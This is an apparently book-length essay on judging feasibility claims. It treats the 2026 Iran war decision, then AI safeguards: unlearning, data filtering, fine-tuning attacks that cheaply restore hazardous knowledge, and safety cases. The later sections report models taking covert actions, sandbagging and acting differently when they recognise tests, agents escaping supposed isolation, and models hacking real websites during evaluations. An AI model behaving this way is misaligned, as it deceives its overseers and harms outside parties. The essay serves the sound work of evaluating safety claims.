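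Trump argues that waiting is dangerous. In *President Trump Delivers Powerful Primetime Address on Operation Epic Fury* (The White House, 2026), he said he had preferred diplomacy, but that Iran had rejected every attempt at an agreement and had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme at a new location after the 2025 strikes. He argued that a nuclear-armed Iran could spread terror without fear of punishment. He had earlier said he expected Iran to attack first, according to *Trump Denies Israel Forced US To Join War Against Iran* (2026). More recently, he has argued that the American blockade of Iranian ports is choking Iran's economy, so he needs neither a deal nor more bombing.

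Netanyahu told reporters in June that the two countries had removed "the danger of immediate annihilation". According to Ynet, he said Israel had promised only to create the conditions for Iranians to remove their rulers. He has also denied talking Trump into the war, saying in March, "I misled no one" (The Week, *'I misled no one': Netanyahu denies dragging US into war with Iran*, 2026).

If Iran would have built and used a bomb, not acting would have been disastrous, and even a war with poor odds of success could have been justified. But the public evidence that Iran would have done so is weak. American intelligence agencies judged through 2025 that Iran had not restarted weapons development, and two days after the war began Grossi said the IAEA had no evidence of a structured programme to make nuclear weapons. There is better evidence that Iran meant to recover from the damage of 2025,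 as the same agencies also judged. Whether that justified a war in February depends on how quickly Iran could have recovered and what else might have stopped it.

### What was half the plan worth?

Dividing the proposal into four aims was good practice. Within a day it showed Trump that two of Netanyahu's aims, the uprising and the new government, were fantasy. But dropping them also changed the value of the other two, because a government that survives an attack can retaliate for months. Israel's reassuring forecasts about the strait assumed a regime too weak to do so.

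A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let a change of regime be worth 100. If the regime survives, let killing its leaders and crippling its forces be worth 20, and let its retaliation cost 50. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime falls, an 80 per cent chance that it survives but the attackers achieve both military aims, and a 10 per cent chance that it survives and they don't. The attack is then worth

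(0.1 × 100) + 0.8 × (20 − 50) − (0.1 × 50) = −19.

If the attackers were certain to achieve the military aims, and the chance of regime change stayed at 10 per cent, the value of the attack would improve only to −17. Better evidence that those aims were achievable would therefore be worth nothing, because it could not change the decision. But if achieving the aims were worth 60 instead of 20, the attack would be worth 13 at the original probabilities. It would break even if they were worth about 44. Trump needed to know how much a military success was worth if the government stayed in power, and how much harm that government's response would do.

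Advisers raised parts of this question. Vice President JD Vance, the strongest opponent of the war, warned of regional chaos and trouble in the strait. Gabbard's warning went further, implying that killing Khamenei might do harm even if the operation went perfectly. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone weighed these risks together against the benefits of achieving only the two military aims. Someone may have done so in a document that remains secret. Rubio's advice, as reported, addressed whether the military could degrade Iran's missiles, but not whether doing so was worth a war.

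The deadline deserved the same scrutiny. In late February the Americans and Israelis learned that Khamenei would be meeting other leaders above ground in daylight, which gave them a "fleeting chance" to kill them. But only the killing was urgent, since Iran's shipyards and missile factories would still have been there in April. Gabbard had questioned the value of the killing.

Vance had proposed something close to a test. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, he wanted to negotiate first and argued that if talks failed, Trump would have more legitimacy for a quick and overwhelming attack. Kurtzer and Miller (2026), in *The Problem With the Idea That Netanyahu Made Trump Attack Iran*, write that Trump's envoys saw no chance of a deal, while the Omani foreign minister and a British adviser who sat in on the last round thought the chance was good. A few more weeks of talks might have shown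 who was right.

Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War* puts Iran's production in mid-2025 at 50 or more missiles a month. At that rate, two months of talks would have added about 100 missiles to an arsenal of very roughly 3,000. The harm from that delay seems modest, unless Trump was right that Iran was about to attack. By waiting, he would also have lost that particular opportunity to kill Khamenei and had to keep a large force in the region.

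### Why the warnings changed so little

On 26 February, Trump asked everyone in the room for their view. Vance repeated his opposition but promised to support whatever the president chose. Caine described the risks and made no recommendation. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, worried about another war in the Middle East but did not think it was her place to say so in front of the generals. The others deferred to Trump.

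Hegseth and Caine also told Trump repeatedly that they could manage any complications, according to officials who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. This was another feasibility claim, and its very broad assurance greatly weakened Caine's own warning about the strait. A more useful claim would have included estimates of how many ships and interceptors it would take to reopen the strait, how long that would take, and how likely it was to work. No published account mentions such an estimate, and nine months later the military still has not restored normal traffic.

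Trump's confidence had some basis in experience. On 3 January American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. Kurtzer and Miller add that Trump felt he had got away with three earlier decisions that many people had warned him against: leaving the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 and bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew a war would be all right, Trump reportedly answered, "Because it always is." But a one-night raid and a few limited strikes are a poor reference class for a campaign to kill a country's leaders and wreck its armed forces. An enemy that responds to a single strike with restraint may not do so when its government is fighting to survive.

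Kelly Adams-Smith, who helped to run the National Security Council's decision process under President Obama, blames the decline of that process. A serious meeting and the preparation for it could have made officials settle on clear political aims, match them to the available means, and weigh the risks. Instead the council has lost much of its staff, and Rubio runs it while also serving as Secretary of State. She suspects that any meetings that still take place are exercises in "groupthink". That doesn't fit Swan and Haberman's account, in which senior people openly ridiculed part of the plan and the vice president opposed all of it, though nobody had to answer their objections.

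No adviser could have bound Trump, and it would be strange if an unelected general could veto an elected president's decision. Congress might have bound him, but as Kurtzer and Miller point out, it never authorised the war.

### A failure of decision or of analysis?

In *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, O'Neill (2026) blames the former failing. He argues that the president's decision-making failed at each stage, while the intelligence agencies' analysis did not. The warnings about the strait, the Gulf states and Khamenei's successor support him, as does the overnight assessment, which was right about the uprising and the change of government. A bad outcome alone does not prove that a decision was bad, since well-judged risks sometimes turn out badly. Here, though, officials had specifically described the worst results to Trump beforehand.

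But O'Neill judges the experts too leniently. They said that crippling Iran's power to threaten its neighbours was achievable, but after 38 days of intense bombing Iran could still hit Gulf states and keep most ships out of the strait. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May on intelligence assessments suggesting that Trump and his military advisers had overestimated the damage they could do to missile sites and underestimated Iran's ability to recover. An official called such coverage "disgraceful". An opinion article from Middle East Forum argues that the intelligence agencies had undercounted Iran's missiles by more than 1,000. Its numbers are uncertain, but the later estimates point the same way. American officials had correctly rejected the most extravagant parts of Netanyahu's plan, which may have made the rest look sounder than it was.

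Some of the warnings were also vague, which made them hard to use and easy to set aside. An attack on the Gulf states was "on the list of potential outcomes", a phrase no more precise than the "fair chance" of 1961. According to Ynet, Gabbard was clearer about the strait, which she thought Iran would "likely" move to close.

The larger failure was still Trump's. He could have asked for the missing probabilities, and he had been told enough to know that the two achievable aims might leave him with a long war. The analysts' mistake about missiles made the attack look better than it was, but correcting it probably would not have stopped him, because he had set aside so many other objections.

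### Stopping conditions and written answers

One remedy is to decide before the action starts which results will make the leader stop, or at least decide again. The 1980 rescue had such a rule, which required at least six working helicopters. *Trump's National Security Decisionmaking Is Broken* (Kurtzer and Miller, 2026) praises the first President Bush for a similar limit in 1991, when he set out to drive Iraq from Kuwait and did not go beyond what the United Nations had authorised.

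The aims of the Iran war were less fixed. The White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) collects officials' statements from March to show that the aims never changed, but the lists differ. On 2 March Trump named four aims, including an end to Iran's support for armed groups abroad. Rubio named only the missiles and the navy that day, but his list on 30 March began with the air force. Some officials wanted to "obliterate" the missiles, whereas Rubio spoke of "severe diminishing". Nobody can ever confirm that the aim of Iran never having a nuclear weapon has been met.

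A president with aims like these can declare victory or carry on whenever he likes. Trump's side announced success in April, but in November he wanted "total victory, not a 93 per cent victory". By August he was considering declaring victory if the strait reopened, although it had been open before he attacked.

A usable condition would have needed a number and a date. For instance, if after six weeks fewer than 100 ships a day were crossing the strait, or the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran still had over 1,000 missiles, Trump would have had to choose again between stopping and continuing, using new estimates of the likely losses from each. Such conditions would have had to stay secret, or Iran would have known how long it had to hold out.

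Stopping conditions would also be weaker in a war than in a raid. A commander can call off a raid by turning his helicopters round, but the United States could not get the strait back simply by ceasing to bomb, so stopping conditions are most useful before the first strike.

The other remedy is to require written answers to serious objections. Gerber's rule that military planners record why they set an alternative aside could also apply to a president's advisers. Hegseth and Caine would have had to explain how they would reopen the strait and what that would leave for other wars. Whoever favoured killing Khamenei would have had to say who was likely to replace him. Trump could still have gone ahead, but he would have seen which objections had no good answer, and others could later have checked the answers against events.

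Nobody has shown that either remedy produces better decisions about war. Kurtzer and Miller acknowledge that George W. Bush had many experienced advisers and still badly misjudged Iraq, and Adams-Smith warns that meetings can replace action. Written dissent might also leak. Lack of time is a poor objection here, because officials assessed Netanyahu's whole proposal overnight and Trump then waited another two weeks to give the order.

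## Testing claims that an AI safety measure works

Companies that build AI models also claim that targeted interventions are feasible. A developer may tell its directors or a regulator that it has changed a model so that the model can no longer help anyone make a biological weapon but remains as useful as before for everything else. The people who must rely on this claim often know little about neural networks.

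A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or enabling a particular harm. Some safeguards change the model itself, while others are separate from it, such as a program that blocks dangerous questions. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it without the separate safeguards, and change it through further training, called fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

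"The model is safe" is as vague as the "fair chance" of 1961. A usable claim has to state which harm the safeguard prevents, against whom, under what conditions and for how long. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares this with how testers certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. A developer could make a similarly specific claim, any part of which testing could show to be false: in the next two years, someone with the weights, no training in biology and $1,000 to spend on fine-tuning will not get the model to answer expert questions about viruses better than by guessing, and the model's scores in other subjects have fallen by less than one point.

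### Removing knowledge after training

Language models learn from text that includes some dangerous material. Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions for *The WMDP Benchmark*, covering biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions come close to weapons knowledge without giving away the most sensitive parts. They also developed an unlearning method, CUT, which disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous topics and tries to preserve it on ordinary text.

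CUT appeared to be precisely targeted. Zephyr-7B, a small model, answered 65.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly before CUT and 29.3 per cent afterwards, when guessing would give 25. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. Li and colleagues were nevertheless cautious in their claims. They recommended unlearning for models that stay on a company's own servers, and acknowledged that CUT did not stop people who held a model's weights from teaching the knowledge back to it. They also reported that scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

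A low score after unlearning can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that it no longer shows it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell the difference. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the facts, the model could only have guessed at the rest. Instead, it recovered at least 88 per cent of its earlier accuracy, whichever common unlearning method they used. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also found that most of the lost performance came back easily, and that simple changes to the questions could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

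Other researchers tried to build safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) called its method, TAR, the first to prove robust under the rigorous tests it considered, which included 28 simulated attackers and up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues repeated three of these tests on the published model, using the developers' own code. The developers had reported that the model's biology score stayed at the level of guessing in two of the tests and rose to about 45 per cent in the third. Qi and colleagues ran each test five times, changing only the random elements. In every test, the highest score from the five runs was above 60 per cent, close to the unprotected model's score. The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, so they had reported their results accurately but had done too few runs.

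An average is a reasonable summary of a bomb's reliability, since the air force gets the average result in the long run, but someone attacking a safeguard can try repeatedly and use only the best result. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of breaking the safeguard, five independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of breaking it at least once (1 − (2/3)⁵). Testers therefore need to report the worst outcome over many runs and the number of runs.

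### Damage to other abilities

Tests also contradicted the claim that the safeguard leaves everything else intact. Qi and colleagues tested the TAR model more widely than its developers had. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74 per cent to 5, and it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The safeguard had also weakened the model's earlier training to refuse other kinds of harmful request, so it complied with 32 per cent of those in one collection, up from 22.

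Broad tests can miss such damage. If closely related questions make up 2 per cent of a general test, a 50-point drop on those questions lowers the overall score by only one point. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore added questions on safe topics closely related to the dangerous ones. They applied RMU, an unlearning method from the same line of work as CUT, to Zephyr-7B. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.7 to 57.6 per cent, but its score on the safe biology questions fell from 98 to 47 per cent.

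They also attacked the unlearned models with a variety of prompts. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and a rival method both reduced the hazardous biology score to about the level of guessing under direct questioning. Under the most successful attack, the rival's score rose to 60 per cent, while RMU's rose only to 28. But RMU had also reduced the score on the safe questions from 100 per cent to 26, so it seems to have resisted the attack by badly damaging the model's general knowledge of biology. These figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI model wrote the 100 safe questions in each subject, and human experts checked only those on computer security. However, a few bad questions are unlikely to explain a fall of 50 points or more.

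### Leaving the knowledge out

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could instead try not to teach the model that knowledge at all. The research group EleutherAI ran the best-known test of this idea. Its blog post *Deep Ignorance* explains that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses to answer. The post adds that some companies report filtering their training data for safety but none describes its methods, so outsiders cannot check their claims.

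In the full study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

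The team also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 per cent on the biology questions that Li and colleagues had written. A model could therefore do fairly well without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

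The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version, and their general abilities showed no decline. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless text, as an ordinary customer might do, did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it soon undid the safeguards added after training.

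In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of fine-tuning a model for ten thousand steps. O'Brien and colleagues had completed four such runs in 17 hours on two advanced chips, so one run takes roughly ten chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the person already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Many people who might misuse a chatbot lack the text or the skill, but a government laboratory would have both.

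Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins instead of human language. They trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. In the largest, filtering noticeably worsened predictions about mutations in viral proteins and left those for other proteins almost unchanged, which is close to what a targeted intervention should do. But restoring the lost ability took at most about 20 chip-hours, or $79, excluding the cost of finding the data, most of which is public. The study also measured only prediction, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate harm from that.

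### Newer methods and what they measure

Several groups have tried to make models' ignorance of dangerous subjects more precise or harder to undo, mostly using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents only made the model as bad as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Undoing the word-and-phrase filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU.

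Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered documents, but at regular intervals during training they pushed the model away from predicting some of the medical text they had removed. Their model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as a model trained without filtering, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. The twentyfold improvement is impressive, but training used about 20 billion tokens (20 per weight), so reversing the safeguard still took only about a ten-thousandth as many tokens as training the model.

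Filtering gave way after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million. The models differed in size and the filters differed in strictness, but the two studies also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer expert questions. A model can probably pick up a field's style and vocabulary long before it learns the facts. Reporting that a safeguard "survived" so much fine-tuning therefore means little unless the developer also says what the model still couldn't do at the end.

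The strength of the simulated attacker varies just as much. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models in which separate modules hold knowledge of virology, computer security and other sensitive fields. The developer can switch a module off for the public and leave it on for approved researchers, so one training run can replace several. With a module off, the models behaved much like ones trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the attacker had only about half a million tokens to train on, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover part of the knowledge.

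Newer work tries to reduce this dependence on one chosen set-up. *TamperTest* measures a model's safety and general abilities throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which shows whether a safeguard fails gradually or all at once. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning is only one kind of tampering, and that users who run a model themselves can use other kinds that take fewer resources. The tests of safes also covered only some kinds of attack, so a door that resisted drills for 15 minutes might still have had a weak lock.

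### Training against covert behaviour

A questionnaire can at least measure what a model knows. Developers also want to prevent certain conduct, such as secretly breaking instructions, hiding information from users or deliberately doing badly in tests. Researchers call this scheming when the model does it to pursue aims that its developers did not intend.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop covert actions by models. The training made these actions much less common in tests, but rare serious failures remained. The models also often remarked in their written reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour.

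Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how it behaves. An invented example shows how badly it can distort a result. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 10 per cent of conversations before training, whether or not it suspects a test. After training it does so in 0.2 per cent of conversations when it suspects a test and in 4 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of evaluations, the evaluators will measure

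(0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 4) = 0.58 per cent.

If it has the same suspicion in only 10 per cent of real conversations, the rate in use will be

(0.1 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 4) = 3.62 per cent.

Based on the tests, the developer would honestly report that the training produced a seventeenfold improvement, when the true improvement was less than threefold.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* goes further and takes the rise in misbehaviour as a sign that awareness, not genuine alignment, had driven the improvement. But a rise in misbehaviour when awareness is suppressed shows only that awareness explains part of the improvement. To find out how large a part, researchers need to suppress awareness in the model from before the training as well and compare the two. Any remaining difference is probably due to the training. A test might also make a model look worse than it is if,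 as the paper's title indicates, some apparent misalignment comes from models' eagerness to please the researchers.

Two studies from 2026 measure evaluation awareness alongside conduct. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls it a "standing confounder", meaning a factor that is always another possible explanation for a result. It uses three measures, two based on the model's written reasoning and one on asking the model directly. An automated judge found signs of awareness in 6 to 23 per cent of episodes with ordinary models, but in no more than 1 per cent with a model the researchers had built to study scheming. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

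*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models work as research assistants and have opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. Another AI model runs each conversation. It can go back to an earlier point and try again, and often does so when the model under test refuses or shows that it has recognised the evaluation. One test can therefore produce several versions of a conversation, and the results depend on how the researchers count them. Keeping only the final versions would discard much of the evidence that models recognised the evaluation. The institute combines the versions in several ways, which at least makes the choice visible.

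Testers can also be mistaken about the physical conditions. In July 2026, AI agents that evaluators believed were isolated turned out not to be.

Tests can also miss rare failures. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out a rate of one covert action in every 1,000 conversations. A popular model might hold a million conversations a day, and at that rate it would take 1,000 covert actions daily. Most might be trivial, but the tests would not have shown whether any were serious. The rule also requires that the tests resemble real use, and evaluation awareness gives a reason to doubt that they do.

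### How long a result lasts

A developer may replace a model within months, and evidence about the old model's safeguards does not necessarily apply to the new one. The new model may be better at recognising tests. It may also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones more easily, which would make filtering less useful.

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering suppresses the unwanted ability more strongly in larger models. The results are less consistent on how hard it is to restore the ability. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring it was harder in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the fine-tuning needed to undo their own method grew fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but for filtering alone it fell slightly. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training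 to recover the ability. None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are far larger, so extending the trends to them is a guess.

Published weights last indefinitely, and the developer can't repair a copy on someone else's computer. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and attackers share what works. A claim that reversing a safeguard costs $80 applies only to 2026 prices. If the cost halves every two years, it will be $20 in 2030. A developer who keeps the weights on her own servers can much more easily keep a promise that a safeguard will work, because she can add safeguards or withdraw the model when somebody finds a weakness.

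### Do several weak safeguards make a strong one?

Developers and safety researchers reasonably reply that no single safeguard has to be perfect if an attacker must get past several. O'Brien and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes seldom line up, and Li and colleagues presented unlearning from the start as one part of a larger system.

There is some evidence that combining safeguards helps. A model trained on filtered data lacks dangerous knowledge but can still use a dangerous passage included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. The combination impaired the use of such passages and resisted several kinds of attack better than either method did alone. However, one test that combined two kinds of attack defeated all the protected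 models, including those with both safeguards.

How much layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that each safeguard stops 90 per cent of attempts. If failures are independent, three of them let through 0.1³, or one attempt in 1,000. Now suppose that one attempt in ten comes from an expert, who beats any given layer 80 per cent of the time. Everyone else beats a layer about 2.2 per cent of the time, so each layer still stops 90 per cent of attempts overall. But three layers now let through

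(0.1 × 0.8³) + (0.9 × 0.022³) ≈ 5.1 per cent,

which is about 50 times as many. The expert's skill is a common cause, like the dust that affected all the helicopters in 1980.

| Layers | Attempts that succeed if layers fail independently | Attempts that succeed with one expert in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.1% |

The values in the right-hand column still fall, so the developers are correct that layers lower the risk. Measuring the remaining risk requires attacking all the layers together, as O'Brien and colleagues did, rather than multiplying the failure rates from separate tests. Even if the layers failed independently, an attacker who made 1,000 separate attempts, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

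Layers of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. Li and colleagues suggest that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen every order. Someone who got past all of a model's safeguards would still have to pass that check, and skill with AI models would be little help. Maiwald and colleagues recommend controlling access to the most dangerous data, since their models needed data on a family of viruses to become good at predicting its proteins. Publishing a model's weights removes the monitoring and blocking that a company could run on its own servers, leaving only the layers inside the model.

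Whether an imperfect safeguard is good enough also depends on how a developer plans to use it. Suppose a filter has a 60 per cent chance of working against the people it needs to stop. If the developer will release the model anyway, adding the filter might lose 1 if it fails and gain 99 if it works. The action threshold, L/(L + B), is then 1 per cent, so she should add it. If she would release the model only because of the filter, releasing it might gain 1 if the filter works and lose 99 if it doesn't. The threshold is then 99 per cent, so she should keep the model back. Critics who dismiss filtering because someone can undo it for $100 risk a false rejection when the model will be released anyway, while a developer who uses the same filter to justify publishing dangerous weights risks a false acceptance.

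## Safety cases and outside review of AI developers' claims

Someone deciding whether to release an AI model receives test results on many separate points and needs an argument that connects them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers can see where they might disagree with a good safety case, but a bad one can convince everyone involved that a dangerous machine is safe.

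### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan without being hit by the enemy, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case that was completed only 18 months earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with another company, QinetiQ, in an independent role. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the inquiry's verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved widely assumed that the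 Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

In the Nimrod safety case, BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many were unfinished. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

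Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A regulator who reads their argument may develop the same bias.

In *The Next Accident Awaits*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014) was unconvinced by the argument about confirmation bias. He asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf, often while working for the manufacturer, did not suffer badly from it. A congressional inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 later weakened his example by finding conflicts of interest in a similar arrangement. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers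 only write them at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

The Nimrod's history supports Leveson, since the belief that the aircraft was safe came before the analysis. It also suggests that an independent assessor has to repeat part of the analysis, or at least read it. Someone should have the job of writing the best case that the system is unsafe, preferably a person who really doubts its safety. A safety case should also list every unresolved doubt at the front. Such a list would have shown the ministry that the analysis of about seven in ten of the Nimrod's hazards was unfinished.

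### A small case for an AI model

Suppose a developer's top claim is that a new model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon. A reviewer should first ask how much help would be meaningful, and to whom. A more definite claim would be that, over the next year, a novice using the model on the company's servers will be less than one percentage point more likely to make a known biological weapon than a novice using a search engine.

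The developer can argue that the model is unable to give such help, or that it could but safeguards prevent it. Most developers would use both arguments:

| Part of the case | Evidence | Where a reviewer should press |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim: the model knows too little to help | Low scores on expert questions; a trial of novices with and without the model | Did the testers use a version that doesn't refuse, and try as hard as a determined user would? |
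| Sub-claim: safeguards block any help it could give | Attacks by a red team | How many attempts did the team make, and what did the best one achieve? |
| Sub-claim: the safeguards cover every user | Records of which conversations they checked | Do they cover staff, contractors and business partners? |
| Assumption: novices lack the practical skill to follow written instructions | Biologists' opinions | Has anyone tested this? |
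| Assumption: nobody steals the model's weights | A security review | Who carried it out, and how recently? |
| Known doubt: the model may have recognised the tests | Signs of recognition in its written reasoning | Would the top claim survive if it had? |

Some of these weaknesses have appeared in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran 133 million contractor conversations over eleven months without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the filters themselves would not have revealed that these conversations were running without them.

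The assumption about practical skill can also be disputed. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One success is little evidence of how often amateurs succeed, and making an explosive is different from making a virus. But the case shows that a developer can't simply assume that a lack of practical skill will stop amateurs.

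Developers can also change the claim. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and Anthropic judges that its models fall short of this. For known weapons, Anthropic now treats several of its best models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*. A company may have good reasons to redefine a threshold, but a reviewer should check whether the model would have crossed the old one.

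### How sure is the developer?

Attempts to quantify confidence in safety cases have had mixed results. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied an established method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not help with cyber attacks. They found that confidence was hard to state as a number, but that trying to do so could improve the case. For the lowest-level claims, which rest directly on evidence, they used language models as the expert panel in a Delphi exercise, in which panellists give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own.

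Other people can repeat and inspect such an exercise, which is an advantage over asking a few colleagues. But language models learn from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also propose a way for developers to decide which possible objections to investigate first, and this may be more useful than the numbers.

Suppose a reviewer of the biological case thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model can give more help than the tests showed, and a 20 per cent chance that the safeguards are weaker than they seemed. The top claim fails only if both are true. If the two doubts are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. But if both would be due to testers who were not very good at getting information out of models, it could be as high as 20 per cent. A safety case therefore needs to state which doubts share a cause as well as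 how large each one is.

Developers mostly express likelihood in words instead of numbers. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist without the company knowing. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's reasoning departs from what its developers would accept. Anthropic supports this claim with four sub-claims, two of which conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together make a strong one, but they add less support if a single mistake would undermine them all. Anthropic lists one possible mistake of this kind among the report's limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

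In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts most of the conclusions but thinks this problem could weaken the tests considerably. thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

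The August report includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Any objections Claude raises may be useful, but its approval is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, since a misaligned model might approve too.

### One report and its review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the 2025 pilot, on sabotage by models, Anthropic (2025) showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate. The exchange over the February 2026 report shows in more detail what a reviewer can find.

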